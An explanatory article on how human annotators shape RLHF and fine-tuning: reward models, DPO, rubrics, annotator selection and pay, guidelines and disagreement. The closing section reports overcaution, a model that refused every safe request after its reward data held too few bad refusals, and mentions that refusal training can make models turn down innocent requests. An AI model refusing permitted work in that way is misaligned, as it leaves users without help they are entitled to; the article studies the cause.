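# Annotation governance for RLHF and supervised fine-tuning: annotators, guidelines, agreement and disputes

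## How human judgments train a language model

Language models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. A developer first trains the model on a very large body of text, much of it from the web, in a stage called pre-training. The model can then continue almost any passage, but it may follow a question with more questions, since these can be as plausible a continuation as an answer. So the developer trains it again, partly on example answers and judgments from people called annotators (many papers call them labellers or raters). Annotation governance means controlling and recording the decisions that shape their work, such as whom to hire, what to tell them and whose answer counts when two of them disagree.

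### One prompt through the pipeline

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) provides the best-known template for this second round of training. It describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, with the help of about 40 contractors found through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data company Scale AI. One of the paper's sample prompts, "List five ideas for how to regain enthusiasm for my career", can illustrate each step.

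An annotator reads the prompt, works out what the user probably wants and writes a good answer, called a demonstration. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the demonstration a more probable response to the prompt. The InstructGPT team did this with about 13,000 prompts. The model tends to pick up whatever the demonstrations have in common. If most annotators open with a line of sympathy, or suggest talking to the manager before resigning, the trained model will tend to do the same, even though nobody wrote a rule requiring it.

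Recognising a good answer is much easier than writing one, which is slow. *Preference Data*, by the textbook author Nathan Lambert, gives this as one of the core reasons for the next step, in which annotators compare responses. The fine-tuned model generates two responses to the career prompt. Response A offers five concrete things to try, while response B repeats the same encouragement in five wordings. A second annotator picks A, and the developer records that A is better than B for this prompt. To collect comparisons faster, Ouyang and colleagues had annotators rank four to nine responses at once. Ranking four responses yields six pairs, and ranking nine yields 36. They gathered rankings for about 33,000 prompts.

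A comparison is a relative judgment and no more. Both responses may be bad, or both good, and the annotator still picks one.

The developer next fits a reward model to the comparisons. This is a second model, usually a copy of the fine-tuned one with its last layer changed, so that it puts out a single number for a prompt and a response instead of text. The link between those numbers and the annotators' choices is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

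P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here P(A preferred to B) is the probability that an annotator who sees both responses picks A, r(A) and r(B) are the scores, or rewards, that the reward model assigns to the two responses, and exp(x) is the constant e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. Suppose the reward model scores A at 1.5 and B at 0.5. The difference is 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and 1/1.37 is about 0.73, so the formula predicts that annotators would choose A about 73 times in 100. With equal scores, the formula gives one half.

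Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to minimise the average penalty over all comparisons. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the response the annotator chose. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the annotator chose A, as predicted, and 1.31 if the annotator chose B. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would give the same prediction in the example. Ouyang and colleagues therefore had to set a zero point themselves, and they shifted the scale so that the annotators' demonstrations scored zero on average.

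The formula assumes that if A scores above B and B above C, then A scores above C, but human preferences can be circular. Lambert adds in *Lecture 8* of his course that preferences drift during and after labelling, that they depend on how the question is framed, and that a single score has to combine helpfulness, honesty, tone, length and taste. The formula also has no term for who made the choice, so conflicting comparisons from different annotators pull the same scores in opposite directions.

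The developer then uses the reward model to train the language model. The language model generates a new response to the career prompt, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the InstructGPT work, this stage used about 31,000 prompts and no new human labels, because the reward model scored the new responses in place of annotators.

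A reward model's scores can safely replace annotators' judgments only for text similar to what the annotators read. The model can give a strange response a high score because nothing like it appeared in the comparisons. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the supervised fine-tuned model. The penalty is a constant β times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the response's current probability and its probability after supervised fine-tuning. A response that is now ten times as probable loses 2.3β from its score. A larger β keeps the language model closer to the demonstrations but limits how far it can be optimized for reward.

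*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, a method that uses the same comparisons without a separate reward model. A response's score is β times the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the model being trained and its probability under the SFT model. DPO puts these scores into the Bradley-Terry formula and trains the language model to predict the annotators' choices.

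Annotators preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. When the two models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT's outputs 85% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that the procedure aligned the model with the stated preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly their annotators and themselves, and did not claim that it captured human values more broadly.

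### Labels from models and from automatic checks

Since 2022, a growing share of the training signal has come from sources other than human annotators. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), the developer Anthropic still had people compare responses for helpfulness, but used a language model to compare them for harmlessness. The model received each pair of responses with a written principle and answered a multiple-choice question about which response fitted the principle better. Anthropic then trained one reward model on both sets of comparisons. People still influence the harmlessness labels by writing the principles, and one sentence in a principle can affect thousands of labels.

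In mathematics and programming, a developer often doesn't need any judge. A program compares the model's answer with a known solution, or runs the model's code against test cases, and the result is the reward. Practitioners call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It requires tasks with a checkable answer, and the career prompt doesn't have one.

Rubrics extend the idea to such prompts. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for one prompt, and a model acting as judge decides which of them a response meets. For the career prompt, a rubric might give three points for offering exactly five ideas, two for ideas the user could start this week, and one for not assuming that the user should resign. If the reward is the weighted share of criteria met, a response that meets all but the second earns 4/6, or 0.67. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) shows that an automatic correctness check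 is a special case of a rubric, with a single criterion. Rubrics are also useful in mathematics, where a check of the final answer does not assess the reasoning behind it. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics that penalize spurious steps that such a check would miss.

*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes a strong dependence on the quality of the verifier, but concludes that training is robust to erroneous rewards. That makes a judge's mistakes less worrying, but it does not help if the rubric specifies the wrong criteria.

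### Where people still judge in 2026

Nobody outside the leading developers knows what share of their preference data comes from people rather than models, and Lambert says the same about the latest systems. It is easier to establish which stages of training involve people.

Safety work relies on human judgment. In the system card for its 2026 models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that it engages workers through data work platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". Adversarial testing means trying to provoke bad behaviour. Style also depends on human judgment, because no program can check which of two poems is better or which explanation is kinder. Brendan Foody, the chief executive of the data vendor Mercor, told the economist Tyler Cowen in *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work* that a poet might write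 a rubric for grading a model's poems, much as an English professor would for students' essays. He conceded that picking the poets comes down to taste, and said one wants some degree of consensus among exceptional people.

So writing rubrics has become annotation work, and so has checking the model judges that apply them. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) tested whether model judges apply criteria correctly, which required correct labels that only people could supply. Hired annotators and an internal group each labelled the full set independently. They gave the same label on 90.4% of the criteria, and the labelling took about 500 hours of skilled work. Agreement was high partly because the researchers had first removed criteria that called for subjective preference. It would probably be lower on criteria about tone or tact.

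AI developers' spending also suggests that they still rely on human judgment. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from developers of AI models, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. Mercor pays roughly two thirds of its revenue to the contractors who do the work.

### Developer, vendor, annotator

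Most annotators do not work for the company whose model they train. The developer decides what behaviour it wants and buys labels from a vendor such as Mercor, Scale AI or Surge AI. The two agree on written instructions, which can run to many pages of definitions, corner cases and priorities. The vendor recruits and tests annotators, assigns tasks and has reviewers check the results. It then returns the labels to the developer, which discards some, combines the rest and trains on them.

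Lambert describes a smaller contract of this kind, worth around $500,000, with weekly deliveries over six weeks. The first weeks are used to calibrate the instructions, and the developer expects to discard more of the early batches than of the later ones. The guidelines may therefore change over the course of a contract, and someone decides, batch by batch, which judgments reach the model.

Information is lost at each handover. A report by the journalist Josh Dzieza, published in Chinese by 凤凰网 as *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026), follows an annotator under the pseudonym Katya. She joined several hundred people on a Mercor project, where they wrote prompts, then ideal answers, then detailed lists of what made an answer ideal. Each task took hours before it went to reviewers. Nobody told her whose model she was training or what the project was for; managers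 spoke only of "the client". The project paused two days after she started, and some days later a supervisor announced its cancellation. An annotator who doesn't know a project's purpose cannot use it to interpret unclear instructions. Once the team has dispersed, nobody can ask its members why a particular answer counted as ideal.

Some information about annotators' judgments can be lost before training. Some early projects asked annotators to mark their preference on an eight-point scale, from strongly preferring one response to strongly preferring the other. Lambert notes that developers reduced each mark to a simple choice between the two before fitting the reward model, which discarded the strength of the preference. A delivered file of chosen and rejected responses may also omit who made each choice, which version of the guidelines they used, and whether a reviewer changed the answer.

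Outsiders see even less, because the instructions normally stay with the developer and its vendor, and default contract terms often forbid the buyer to release the data. Lambert describes an "unaudited gap" in *Lecture 8*. OpenAI, for instance, publishes a Model Spec describing how its models should behave, but outsiders cannot trace the path from such a document through the annotators' labels to what a model does.

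### What there is to govern

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, groups the decisions in this chain under four headings: selecting annotators, instructing them, validating their work, and aggregation, meaning the rule that turns several people's labels on one item into training data. The right choices depend on whether the annotators are there to extend the designers' judgment, supply evidence or exercise some authority of their own. In practice, teams also make decisions that Coyne doesn't list, such as who may change the guidelines during a project, who settles a disputed label and which batches to discard.

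Developers need to control these decisions, or their records will only document what a vendor happened to do. They also need the records to explain their models later. For example, the InstructGPT team put helpfulness to the user first during training, even when a request was potentially harmful, but asked annotators to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. Ouyang and colleagues recorded this difference, so someone who finds the model complying with a harmful request can consider that the annotators may have done what the team asked. Without that record, the same behaviour would look like careless labelling, and replacing the annotators would seem the obvious remedy but would not fix the cause.

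## Who the annotators are and how they are chosen

A developer could hire annotators who think like its own staff, annotators who know the subject, or a random sample of the public. Which choice makes sense depends on which of Coyne's three roles the annotators are to fill: extension, evidence or authority.

### Extension, evidence and authority

Under the extension view, annotators apply the designers' judgment to the many cases the designers have no time to look at. A good annotator answers as the designers would have, and the designers can overrule answers they disagree with. The developer should therefore recruit people whose judgments match its own and drop those who diverge too far.

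Under evidence, annotators tell the designers something the designers don't already know. This may be a fact, such as whether a response gives the correct dose of a drug, and then the developer needs people with the relevant expertise. It may also be what a community thinks, such as whether most people would find a lyric offensive. Individual annotators then need no special qualification, as long as the pool as a whole resembles the community. (A developer could instead look for people who are unusually good at sensing what others think.)

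Authority, by contrast, does not depend on the annotators being right. Annotators with authority act as a "mini-legislature" whose decisions bind the developer, even when it disagrees, because of who the annotators are. A lone freelancer lacks this standing. Coyne thinks a group could acquire it by being a random or representative sample of the population, if the developer consents to be bound. He concedes that this consent is seldom explicit. A company has hardly given it if it remains free to discard any batch of annotations it dislikes.

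An annotator who reads two responses and picks the better one overall may be doing all of these jobs at once. Coyne's main advice is to split annotation into separate dimensions, each with its own annotators, instructions and checks. His examples show how far the recruiting would then vary:

| What the annotators judge | Role | Whom to recruit |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the model should sound excited or neutral | Extension | People who share the developer's taste |
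| Whether a medication dose is correct | Evidence about facts | People with medical knowledge |
| Whether repeating offensive words from popular music is offensive | Evidence about community views | A pool that resembles the community |
| Whether the model should say who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer | Authority | A random, representative sample |

The election example has a factual answer, but Coyne classifies it under authority because the decision to refuse raises a question of democratic legitimacy. He gives the developer the final decision on tone because the product belongs to the developer.

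Splitting judgments by dimension costs more, and it leaves open how much each dimension should count when a response does well on one and badly on another. Coyne replies that a single overall judgment already weights the dimensions, but without stating the weights. He objects more firmly to mixing roles within one dimension. Authority and extension cannot be combined, because choosing annotators for their agreement with the designers destroys the independence that authority requires. A developer that hires for agreement and then presents the result as the public's verdict shifts responsibility onto people who never had the power to decide.

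### Two pools from 2022

Two early projects published unusually full accounts of their annotators, and they chose them in very different ways. One was InstructGPT, which Coyne classes as extension. Ouyang and colleagues had candidates flag sensitive text, defined as text likely to provoke strong negative feelings, and rank model responses, then compared the results with their own flags and rankings. Candidates also answered a few sensitive prompts, and the researchers graded the answers from 1 to 7. The researchers made the final choice subjectively, using soft cutoffs of 75% agreement on the flags and rankings and 6 out of 7 for the writing. They could not legally hire by demographic group but wanted annotators who could between them spot offence in many areas, so they also asked candidates for which topics or cultural groups they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. Coyne points out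 that the aim of covering many areas fits evidence better than extension.

Anthropic took a looser approach, described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). Its researchers invited US workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to converse with a model and choose between its responses, and largely let them decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. About 20 people produced some 80% of the data. The researchers read these people's conversations and kept on those who wrote with sophistication and variety. They did not filter anyone on agreement, though they banned a few whose data was very poor. The final group of about 30 "select" annotators came in roughly equal parts from Mechanical Turk and Upwork. When the researchers later compared their own choices with the annotators',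 they matched about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

Both teams surveyed their annotators:

| | InstructGPT (19 replies) | Anthropic, general pool (115) | Anthropic, select group (28) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 44% | 52% | 46% |
| Under 35 | 74% | 25% | 46% |
| White | 32% | 82% | 68% |
| College degree or higher | 89% | 64% | 71% |

The InstructGPT annotators were also far more international: 22% gave their nationality as Filipino, 22% as Bangladeshi and 17% as American. Neither pool closely resembles the users of a chatbot sold worldwide. The percentages are shares of annotators rather than of labels, and a few prolific annotators can contribute more labels to the training data than a hundred occasional ones. Since both surveys were anonymous, nobody could work out which labels came from which group.

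The sociologist Antonio Casilli, who interviewed workers from 30 countries, found that annotators are mostly between 18 and 30, live in low-wage countries and earn little for their level of education, according to an AFP report carried as Dawn's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025). Vendors also recruit specialists. Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI, has advertised for biologists, Malay speakers and people who can discuss code in Spanish, at $30 to $50 an hour. Nieman Lab found that reporters with more than a decade of experience were grading the accuracy and grammar of responses for Outlier, and Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* includes a journalist who had worked for Meta. There is little public information about who annotated any particular recent model. Chalkidis (2025), in *Decoding Alignment*,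 reviewed the documentation of six model families, including GPT, Claude and Gemini, and found limited detail on how developers select and train annotators or how the annotators' backgrounds might influence the data.

### From the first test to removal

Researchers usually begin the qualification process by carefully labeling a small set of items. Candidates then take a test made up of these "gold items", with the researchers' labels as the correct answers.

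Candidates who pass screening receive training, which Chinese rules on generative AI require. The InstructGPT team onboarded its annotators, wrote detailed instructions for each task and answered questions in a shared chat room.

Once the real work begins, the developer keeps checking annotators. It mixes more gold items into the ordinary ones, ideally so that annotators cannot tell them apart, and sends some ordinary items to several people to see whether they agree. It also needs to repeat the qualifying test from time to time, because instructions can change. Ouyang and colleagues changed theirs over the course of their project, and someone who qualified under an early version has not shown that they can apply a later one. The developer gives more training to annotators whose answers fall short, or removes them.

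Short tests often pass weak annotators and fail good ones. Suppose the pass mark is 15 out of 20 gold items. An annotator who matches the gold label on only 65% of such items in the long run still passes about one time in four, while one who matches it on 80% fails about one time in five. With 100 items and a pass mark of 75, these error rates fall to about 2% and 9%. Letting results accumulate over some weeks is therefore safer than dismissing people after one bad day.

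Gold items also need a task that stays the same for everybody. Bai and colleagues could not make them work because every annotator was having a different conversation with a model that kept changing, so they tried having annotators review each other's conversations instead. Choosing between responses became harder as conversations grew more sophisticated. Annotators who often raised difficult topics therefore tended to get lower agreement scores, and a cutoff on that score would have removed some of the people Anthropic most wanted to keep.

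Anthropic selected annotators on the guess that people who write well also judge well. When its researchers compared annotators' performance as reviewers with their own impressions of the same people's conversations, the two matched poorly. The guess may have been wrong, or the review scores may have been a bad measure of judgment, but Anthropic still got a usable assistant from the data.

### Screening and dissent

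A test that scores annotators on agreement with the researchers cannot distinguish carelessness from honest disagreement. Someone who finds a joke harmless when the researchers flagged it loses the same point as someone who didn't read it. If the developer wants to learn what a community finds offensive, choosing annotators with this test excludes some of the views it wants to learn about, which Coyne calls self-defeat.

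Screening can also by itself raise later agreement scores, even if neither the guidelines nor the task has improved. Suppose each annotator matches the researchers on a yes-or-no question 65% of the time, independently of the others. Two annotators agree when both match or both miss, which happens in 0.65² + 0.35², or 54.5%, of cases. If the developer keeps only people who match 80% of the time, agreement rises to 68%.

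The InstructGPT project allows a rough check, because the team also hired a second group of annotators from the same vendors without screening them. The unscreened annotators agreed with one another 77.3% of the time (±1.3 points), compared with 72.6% (±1.5 points) for the screened ones. The difference is larger than the margins of error and in the opposite direction to the prediction.

One possible reason is that the independence assumption fails. Unscreened annotators can agree with each other very often if they share a view that the researchers do not hold. The screening also favoured people who notice borderline content, and they may have found more to disagree about. Assignment to the two groups was not random, so other differences could also have contributed. Still, the result is good evidence that screening does not always inflate agreement. It does not show whether the rejected candidates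 included dissenters, because Ouyang and colleagues published no breakdown of those who failed.

How much this matters depends on the role. Under extension, the test is meant to turn away people who disagree, and for drug doses a test against known answers is plainly right. For offensiveness or politics, a developer can still test for care with items that have only one defensible answer, such as which of two responses contains the five ideas the user asked for, and not count contested items toward the pass mark.

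### False and careless work

The person who passes an annotator test may not be the person who does the work. In *Scams and Shadow Workers*, an investigation of the black market in annotator accounts, the campaign group AlgorithmWatch reports that owners of accounts based in the United States or Europe hire a "tasker" elsewhere, usually in a poorer country, and split the wage with them. One WhatsApp group took its name from Remotasks, a Scale AI platform, though AlgorithmWatch saw no sign of an official connection. In such cases, the vendor's records show the nationality and test results of the account owner, who did not do the annotation.

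Other annotators hand the work to a chatbot. For *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* (2025), Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues asked crowd workers to write summaries, which is laborious for people but easy for a language model. They trained a classifier on human summaries from before such models existed and on summaries by ChatGPT and GPT-4, then used it to sort the new submissions. They found that workers often used language models, which can make their output more uniform. In an earlier experiment in Lausanne, described in *Generated Data Fouls Human Datasets*, 44 Mechanical Turk workers summarised medical abstracts. The researchers estimated that AI had done between 33% and 46% of the work, according to Equity Mates' *The people paid to train AI are outsourcing their work to AI*.

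Those figures come from a task where shortcuts are tempting, and the rate among annotators working for AI developers could be quite different. Chatbot use may also be harder to detect there. Reviewers can examine the text of a demonstration, but a comparison records only a click, which looks the same whether or not a chatbot suggested it.

Futurism, citing internal documents obtained by the magazine Inc., reported that contributors to a Scale AI programme meant to supply Google with experts submitted large amounts of what the documents called spam between March 2023 and April 2024. It included gibberish, false information and GPT-generated reasoning, and many of the spammers still got paid. In September 2026 the journalist Joseph Cox reported in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (2026) that several contractors working on OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for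 using AI. The agencies involved manage more than 10,000 contractors and audit them for such shortcuts, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (2026).

Audits at that scale need an appeals process, because a detector that wrongly flags only 1% of honest annotators would accuse 100 out of 10,000. Annotators who paste prompts into another company's chatbot or rent out their accounts can also put users' privacy at risk. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reports that some people who work on OpenAI's models read real users' prompts, which can contain sensitive personal information.

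### Pay, time limits and training

Much of the evidence on working conditions comes from unions and campaigners, who have an interest in what it shows. For *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a Communications Workers of America report, the union's Alphabet branch and the campaign group TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15. The median worker earned $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. Of those surveyed, 87% said they were regularly given tasks they had not been adequately trained for. Among workers whose tasks came with estimated completion times, more than half felt the time was often too short to do the task accurately. Workers also complained of unclear evaluation metrics and unpaid training. The two groups conclude that such conditions make AI systems riskier, which is plausible, but their survey measured opinions about the work,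 not the quality of the labels.

Google's raters at the contractor GlobalLogic told the Guardian that wages started at $16 an hour for generalists and $21 for "super raters", according to the extracts in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (2025). Some of the raters were glad of the work. AlgorithmWatch interviewed more than 50 contractors for Outlier and its competitors, and accuses the industry in *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* of cutting wages to the bare minimum.

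Pay outside the United States can be far lower. A Venezuelan annotator in Colombia told AFP that she earned between 5 and 25 US cents per task across five platforms, Dawn reported. Ephantus Kanyugi, vice-president of the Data Labelers Association, a Nairobi labour group with about 800 members, described people working up to 20 hours a day and sometimes not getting paid. Workers have also sued Scale AI in the United States over unpaid wages, their classification as contractors and exposure to traumatic content. The company declined to comment on the cases but told AFP that it warns workers before sensitive tasks, lets them stop at any time, offers mental-health resources and an anonymous hotline, and pays hourly rates at or above the local minimum wage.

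The InstructGPT annotators were much happier. Of the 19 who answered a voluntary survey, about 89% agreed that their pay was fair, and all of them found the instructions clear. They belonged to a small team that could reach the researchers daily, so their answers may not apply to a platform with thousands of workers.

Bai and colleagues come closest to showing that the method of payment affects the data itself. They paid Mechanical Turk workers by the task and most Upwork workers by the hour. The select group had similar numbers of workers from each platform, but the Mechanical Turk workers supplied 80 to 85% of the comparisons in a typical week, partly because pay by the task rewarded quick conversations. The researchers found it easier to get very high-quality conversations from workers paid by the hour. Annotators also often preferred responses with links that did not work, even though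 the researchers had warned them that the model invents web addresses. Workers paid by the task earn nothing extra for the time they spend checking links.

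## Annotation guidelines and the form of the question

Annotation guidelines are written instructions for annotators on what to look for in a response and what to do when it is good in one respect and bad in another. Annotators then answer a particular question, such as which of two responses is better or whether a response contains violence. Both the guidelines and the question affect the labels, sometimes in ways nobody on the project intended.

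### What guidelines contain

OpenAI's instructions for InstructGPT are still a common model. In the version for the final evaluation, Ouyang and colleagues first asked annotators to read a user's request and judge whether several outputs were helpful, truthful and harmless. They defined each term and listed examples. A helpful output answers the question the user meant to ask, even if it was badly worded, and doesn't assume that "football" means American football. If a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, a truthful output rejects the premise. The instructions also covered priorities and ties. Annotators could decide borderline cases by asking which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant who was trying to help them. They could skip a prompt if the task was very unclear, and take hard cases to the researchers in the chat room.

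Guidelines can be much more mechanical. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) gives a simplified OpenAI rule for scoring responses to requests the model should refuse. A short apology with a statement that the model can't help scores 7. The annotator deducts a point for each undesirable quality, such as judgmental language, and gives a score of 1 to any response that contains disallowed content.

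Worked examples make definitions concrete, but annotators who write text tend to copy them. Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, studied the instructions for 14 datasets of questions that crowd workers wrote to test language models. On average, 73% of the examples in a dataset's instructions shared one pattern of words, and the same pattern appeared in about 60% of the questions the workers wrote. In a dataset testing whether models know how long events last, every example used "how long", and so did 88% of the workers' questions, although "for how much time" would also have worked. When the researchers removed the examples from two datasets' instructions, the patterns became much rarer.

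The copying affected the models too. Parmar and colleagues trained models only on questions with the pattern. On questions without it, the smaller models scored about a quarter lower and the larger ones about 8% lower. Longer lists of examples did not reliably help, so the researchers suggest showing each annotator a different random sample from a growing pool. The same thing could easily happen with demonstrations. If every sample answer in the guidelines ends with an offer of further help, many of the annotators' answers and the trained model's answers probably will too.

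### One stated rule or each annotator's own view

Before writing guidelines, a developer has to decide whether it wants the annotators' own opinions. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish two approaches. In prescriptive annotation, the guidelines spell out one belief and every annotator applies it. In descriptive annotation, annotators give their own views and the dataset works like a survey. They argue that most projects have chosen neither approach, so their data neither represents a range of views nor applies one view consistently.

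Suppose a user asks for a joke about a colleague who is turning 60, and the model writes one about him needing help to open an email. The developer asks ten annotators whether the joke is demeaning. In a descriptive project, they judge whether they personally find it demeaning, and three say yes. In a prescriptive project, the guidelines define a joke as demeaning if it relies on a stereotype about a group, including an age group, and nine say yes.

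The three yeses in the descriptive project are information about how people react, which a majority vote would discard. The single no in the prescriptive project is a problem to fix, because either that annotator misapplied the rule or the rule does not cover a user who asked for a joke about age. The joke gets opposite majority labels in the two projects, although the ten annotators may feel exactly the same about it in both.

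Röttger and colleagues tested the difference by randomly splitting 60 annotators into three groups to label the same 200 tweets as hateful or not. The first group gave their personal view. The second group used detailed guidelines to decide whether each tweet met the criteria for hate speech. The third group answered the same question as the second but was given only a short definition of hate speech.

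| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Give your own view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Apply a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa measures agreement, with 0 meaning no more than chance and 1 meaning complete agreement. The third group's question sounded like a rule, but its members disagreed as much as people who were giving opinions, and on much the same posts. A developer that supplies a one-line definition of "harmful" has therefore probably collected opinions, whatever it intended. The second group's high score shows that people can apply a detailed rule consistently, but not that the rule is a good one. Comparing two long responses is also harder than labelling a tweet.

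Each approach has drawbacks. Prescriptive guidelines can be very long, and one set that a whistleblower leaked from Facebook in 2021 ran to 300 pages. Even long guidelines leave gaps, which annotators fill with their own judgment, but outsiders can at least read the rules and object to them. A descriptive project needs dozens or hundreds of annotators per item to represent a population, and its designers often cannot tell a sincere minority view from a mistake.

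The choice between prescriptive guidelines and descriptive questions should depend on the annotators' role. Prescriptive guidelines suit annotators who extend the designers' judgment, while descriptive questions suit a developer that wants evidence of what a community thinks. Coyne recommends wording that makes the role clear. Annotators extend the designers' judgment when asked "Which best fits company policy?", provide evidence when asked whether most people would find a response offensive, and act as authorities when asked whether the system should be able to produce the response at all.

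Coyne criticises the InstructGPT instructions for leaving annotators unsure whether to judge helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness by company policy, their own standards or the community's. He suspects that such vagueness partly explains the low agreement in many projects. The annotators called the instructions clear, but two people can find an instruction clear and still read it differently.

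### Priorities and discretion

Even good definitions don't tell an annotator whether to choose a more helpful response or a safer one. For the final evaluation, Ouyang and colleagues told annotators to usually prefer the more truthful and harmless output. They were to prefer the more helpful one only if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about a high-stakes matter such as medical or legal advice. Annotators still had to decide what "much" and "slightly" meant. Under this rule, they could prefer an excellent packing list with one doubtful tip to a dull but accurate list, but a doubtful tip about medication should count for much more.

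Ouyang and colleagues put helpfulness first in the training labels because the reverse order would have meant teaching the model to refuse some requests. That raised design questions they left for later. Acceptable risk varies between applications, and a model that learns to refuse may also refuse innocent requests.

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic mostly let annotators interpret "helpful" and "harmful" for themselves, but told them that lying isn't helpful. They also avoided asking annotators to trade helpfulness against harmlessness. Annotators asked for help in some conversations and chose the more helpful response, while in others they tried to provoke the model and chose the more *harmful* response. Each conversation continued from the chosen response, so the conversations meant to provoke the model grew steadily worse. The researchers believed this made it harder to train a model that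 was both helpful and harmless, and they advised others to have annotators choose the better response throughout.

Chalkidis surveyed later documentation for six model families and found that the developers rarely specify how to rank their objectives when these conflict.

If the developer doesn't rank the principles that annotators apply, the annotator does. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) calls this latitude alignment discretion and compares it with a judge's discretion. In one example, a user reports tiredness and trouble concentrating. An annotator who cares most about calming the user may prefer a response that recommends rest, while one who puts expert advice first will prefer a response that sends the user to a doctor. The data include the annotator's choice but not the reason for it.

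To measure this discretion, Buyl and colleagues used two public datasets of human comparisons, PKU-SafeRLHF and the harmlessness part of Anthropic's data. They took 21 principles from a separate project, such as being helpful or rejecting cruelty, and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to label which response in each pair, if either, each principle favoured. A pair shows consensus if at least one principle favours a response and none favours the other, conflict if principles favour different responses, and indifference if no principle favours either.

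Principles conflicted in 15 to 20% of pairs. For these pairs, the researchers calculated how often annotators sided with one principle over another, which they call supremacy. They then gave each principle a priority score, using the Bradley-Terry formula with principles in place of responses. In the Anthropic data, rejecting conspiracy theories, racism and cruelty ranked near the top and being helpful or obedient near the bottom, which is unsurprising in data about harm. No principle won every conflict.

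Where there was consensus among the principles, annotators chose the other response in 28.9% of cases in the Anthropic data and 14.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF. Buyl and colleagues call this arbitrariness, which is too strong a word because the annotators had never seen the 21 principles and GPT-4o can misread a principle. GPT-4o's choices went against the consensus less than 1% of the time because it was mostly agreeing with its own readings of the principles. The conflict rate also depends on the list of principles, and a longer list would probably produce more conflicts. The supremacy results are more useful because they show an order of priorities that nobody had written down for the annotators.

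A last measure, discrepancy, is the share of pairs of principles that two judges rank in opposite order. On the Anthropic data, two reward models trained on the human choices differed from the annotators on 14% and 21% of these pairs. Language models trained with those reward models differed on 71% and 44%, slightly more than before that training. So the reward models largely learned the annotators' priorities, but the language models may not have. The evidence about the language models is weaker, because the researchers asked them which response they preferred and did not check which principles the models followed in their own writing.

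### Pilots, gaps and revisions

Guidelines need testing before the main collection begins because nobody foresees every case. In a pilot, several annotators label the same small set of items, and the team measures their agreement and reads the items on which they differ. In a prescriptive project, the team responds to each disagreement by giving the annotator more training if they misread the rule, or by revising the rule if it was unclear. The team then tests the new version on fresh items. Labels made under the old version may now be wrong, so the team has to relabel the affected items, discard them, or at least record which version each label followed.

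Teams continue to revise guidelines while they collect data. The InstructGPT team at first asked annotators whether an output was "potentially harmful", then dropped the question because they had to speculate about how someone would use the text. It asked narrower questions instead, such as whether the output denigrated a protected class.

Revisions can also leave contradictions behind. OpenAI's published instructions for rating toxic text first give a scale of 0 to 2 for how plausibly an output continues the input, then define the scale as 1 to 7, with 1 for an implausible continuation. A later example treats a 2 as plausible, a score that is probably left over from an earlier draft.

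Mu and colleagues report that when instructions at OpenAI were incomplete, annotators could fall back on their own biases, and the model could become overcautious or scold users. In one experiment, some annotators ranking responses about self-harm favoured those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped people elsewhere. Researchers audited a sample of the labels every week to find such gaps. For example, they had to keep explaining what they meant when they asked annotators to collect "diverse" responses.

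These audits missed a gap in the instructions, which did not specify how often annotators should include a bad refusal among the responses to a safe request. The annotators had been labelling similar prompts for months and had detailed rules for rating four responses to each prompt from 1 to 7. But only a third of the safe requests had a bad refusal, so the reward model was trained on three times as many good refusals as bad ones. After training on the annotators' data, the model refused every safe request in the evaluation. The safety comparisons were enough to cause this even though they made up just 1% of the reward model's data.

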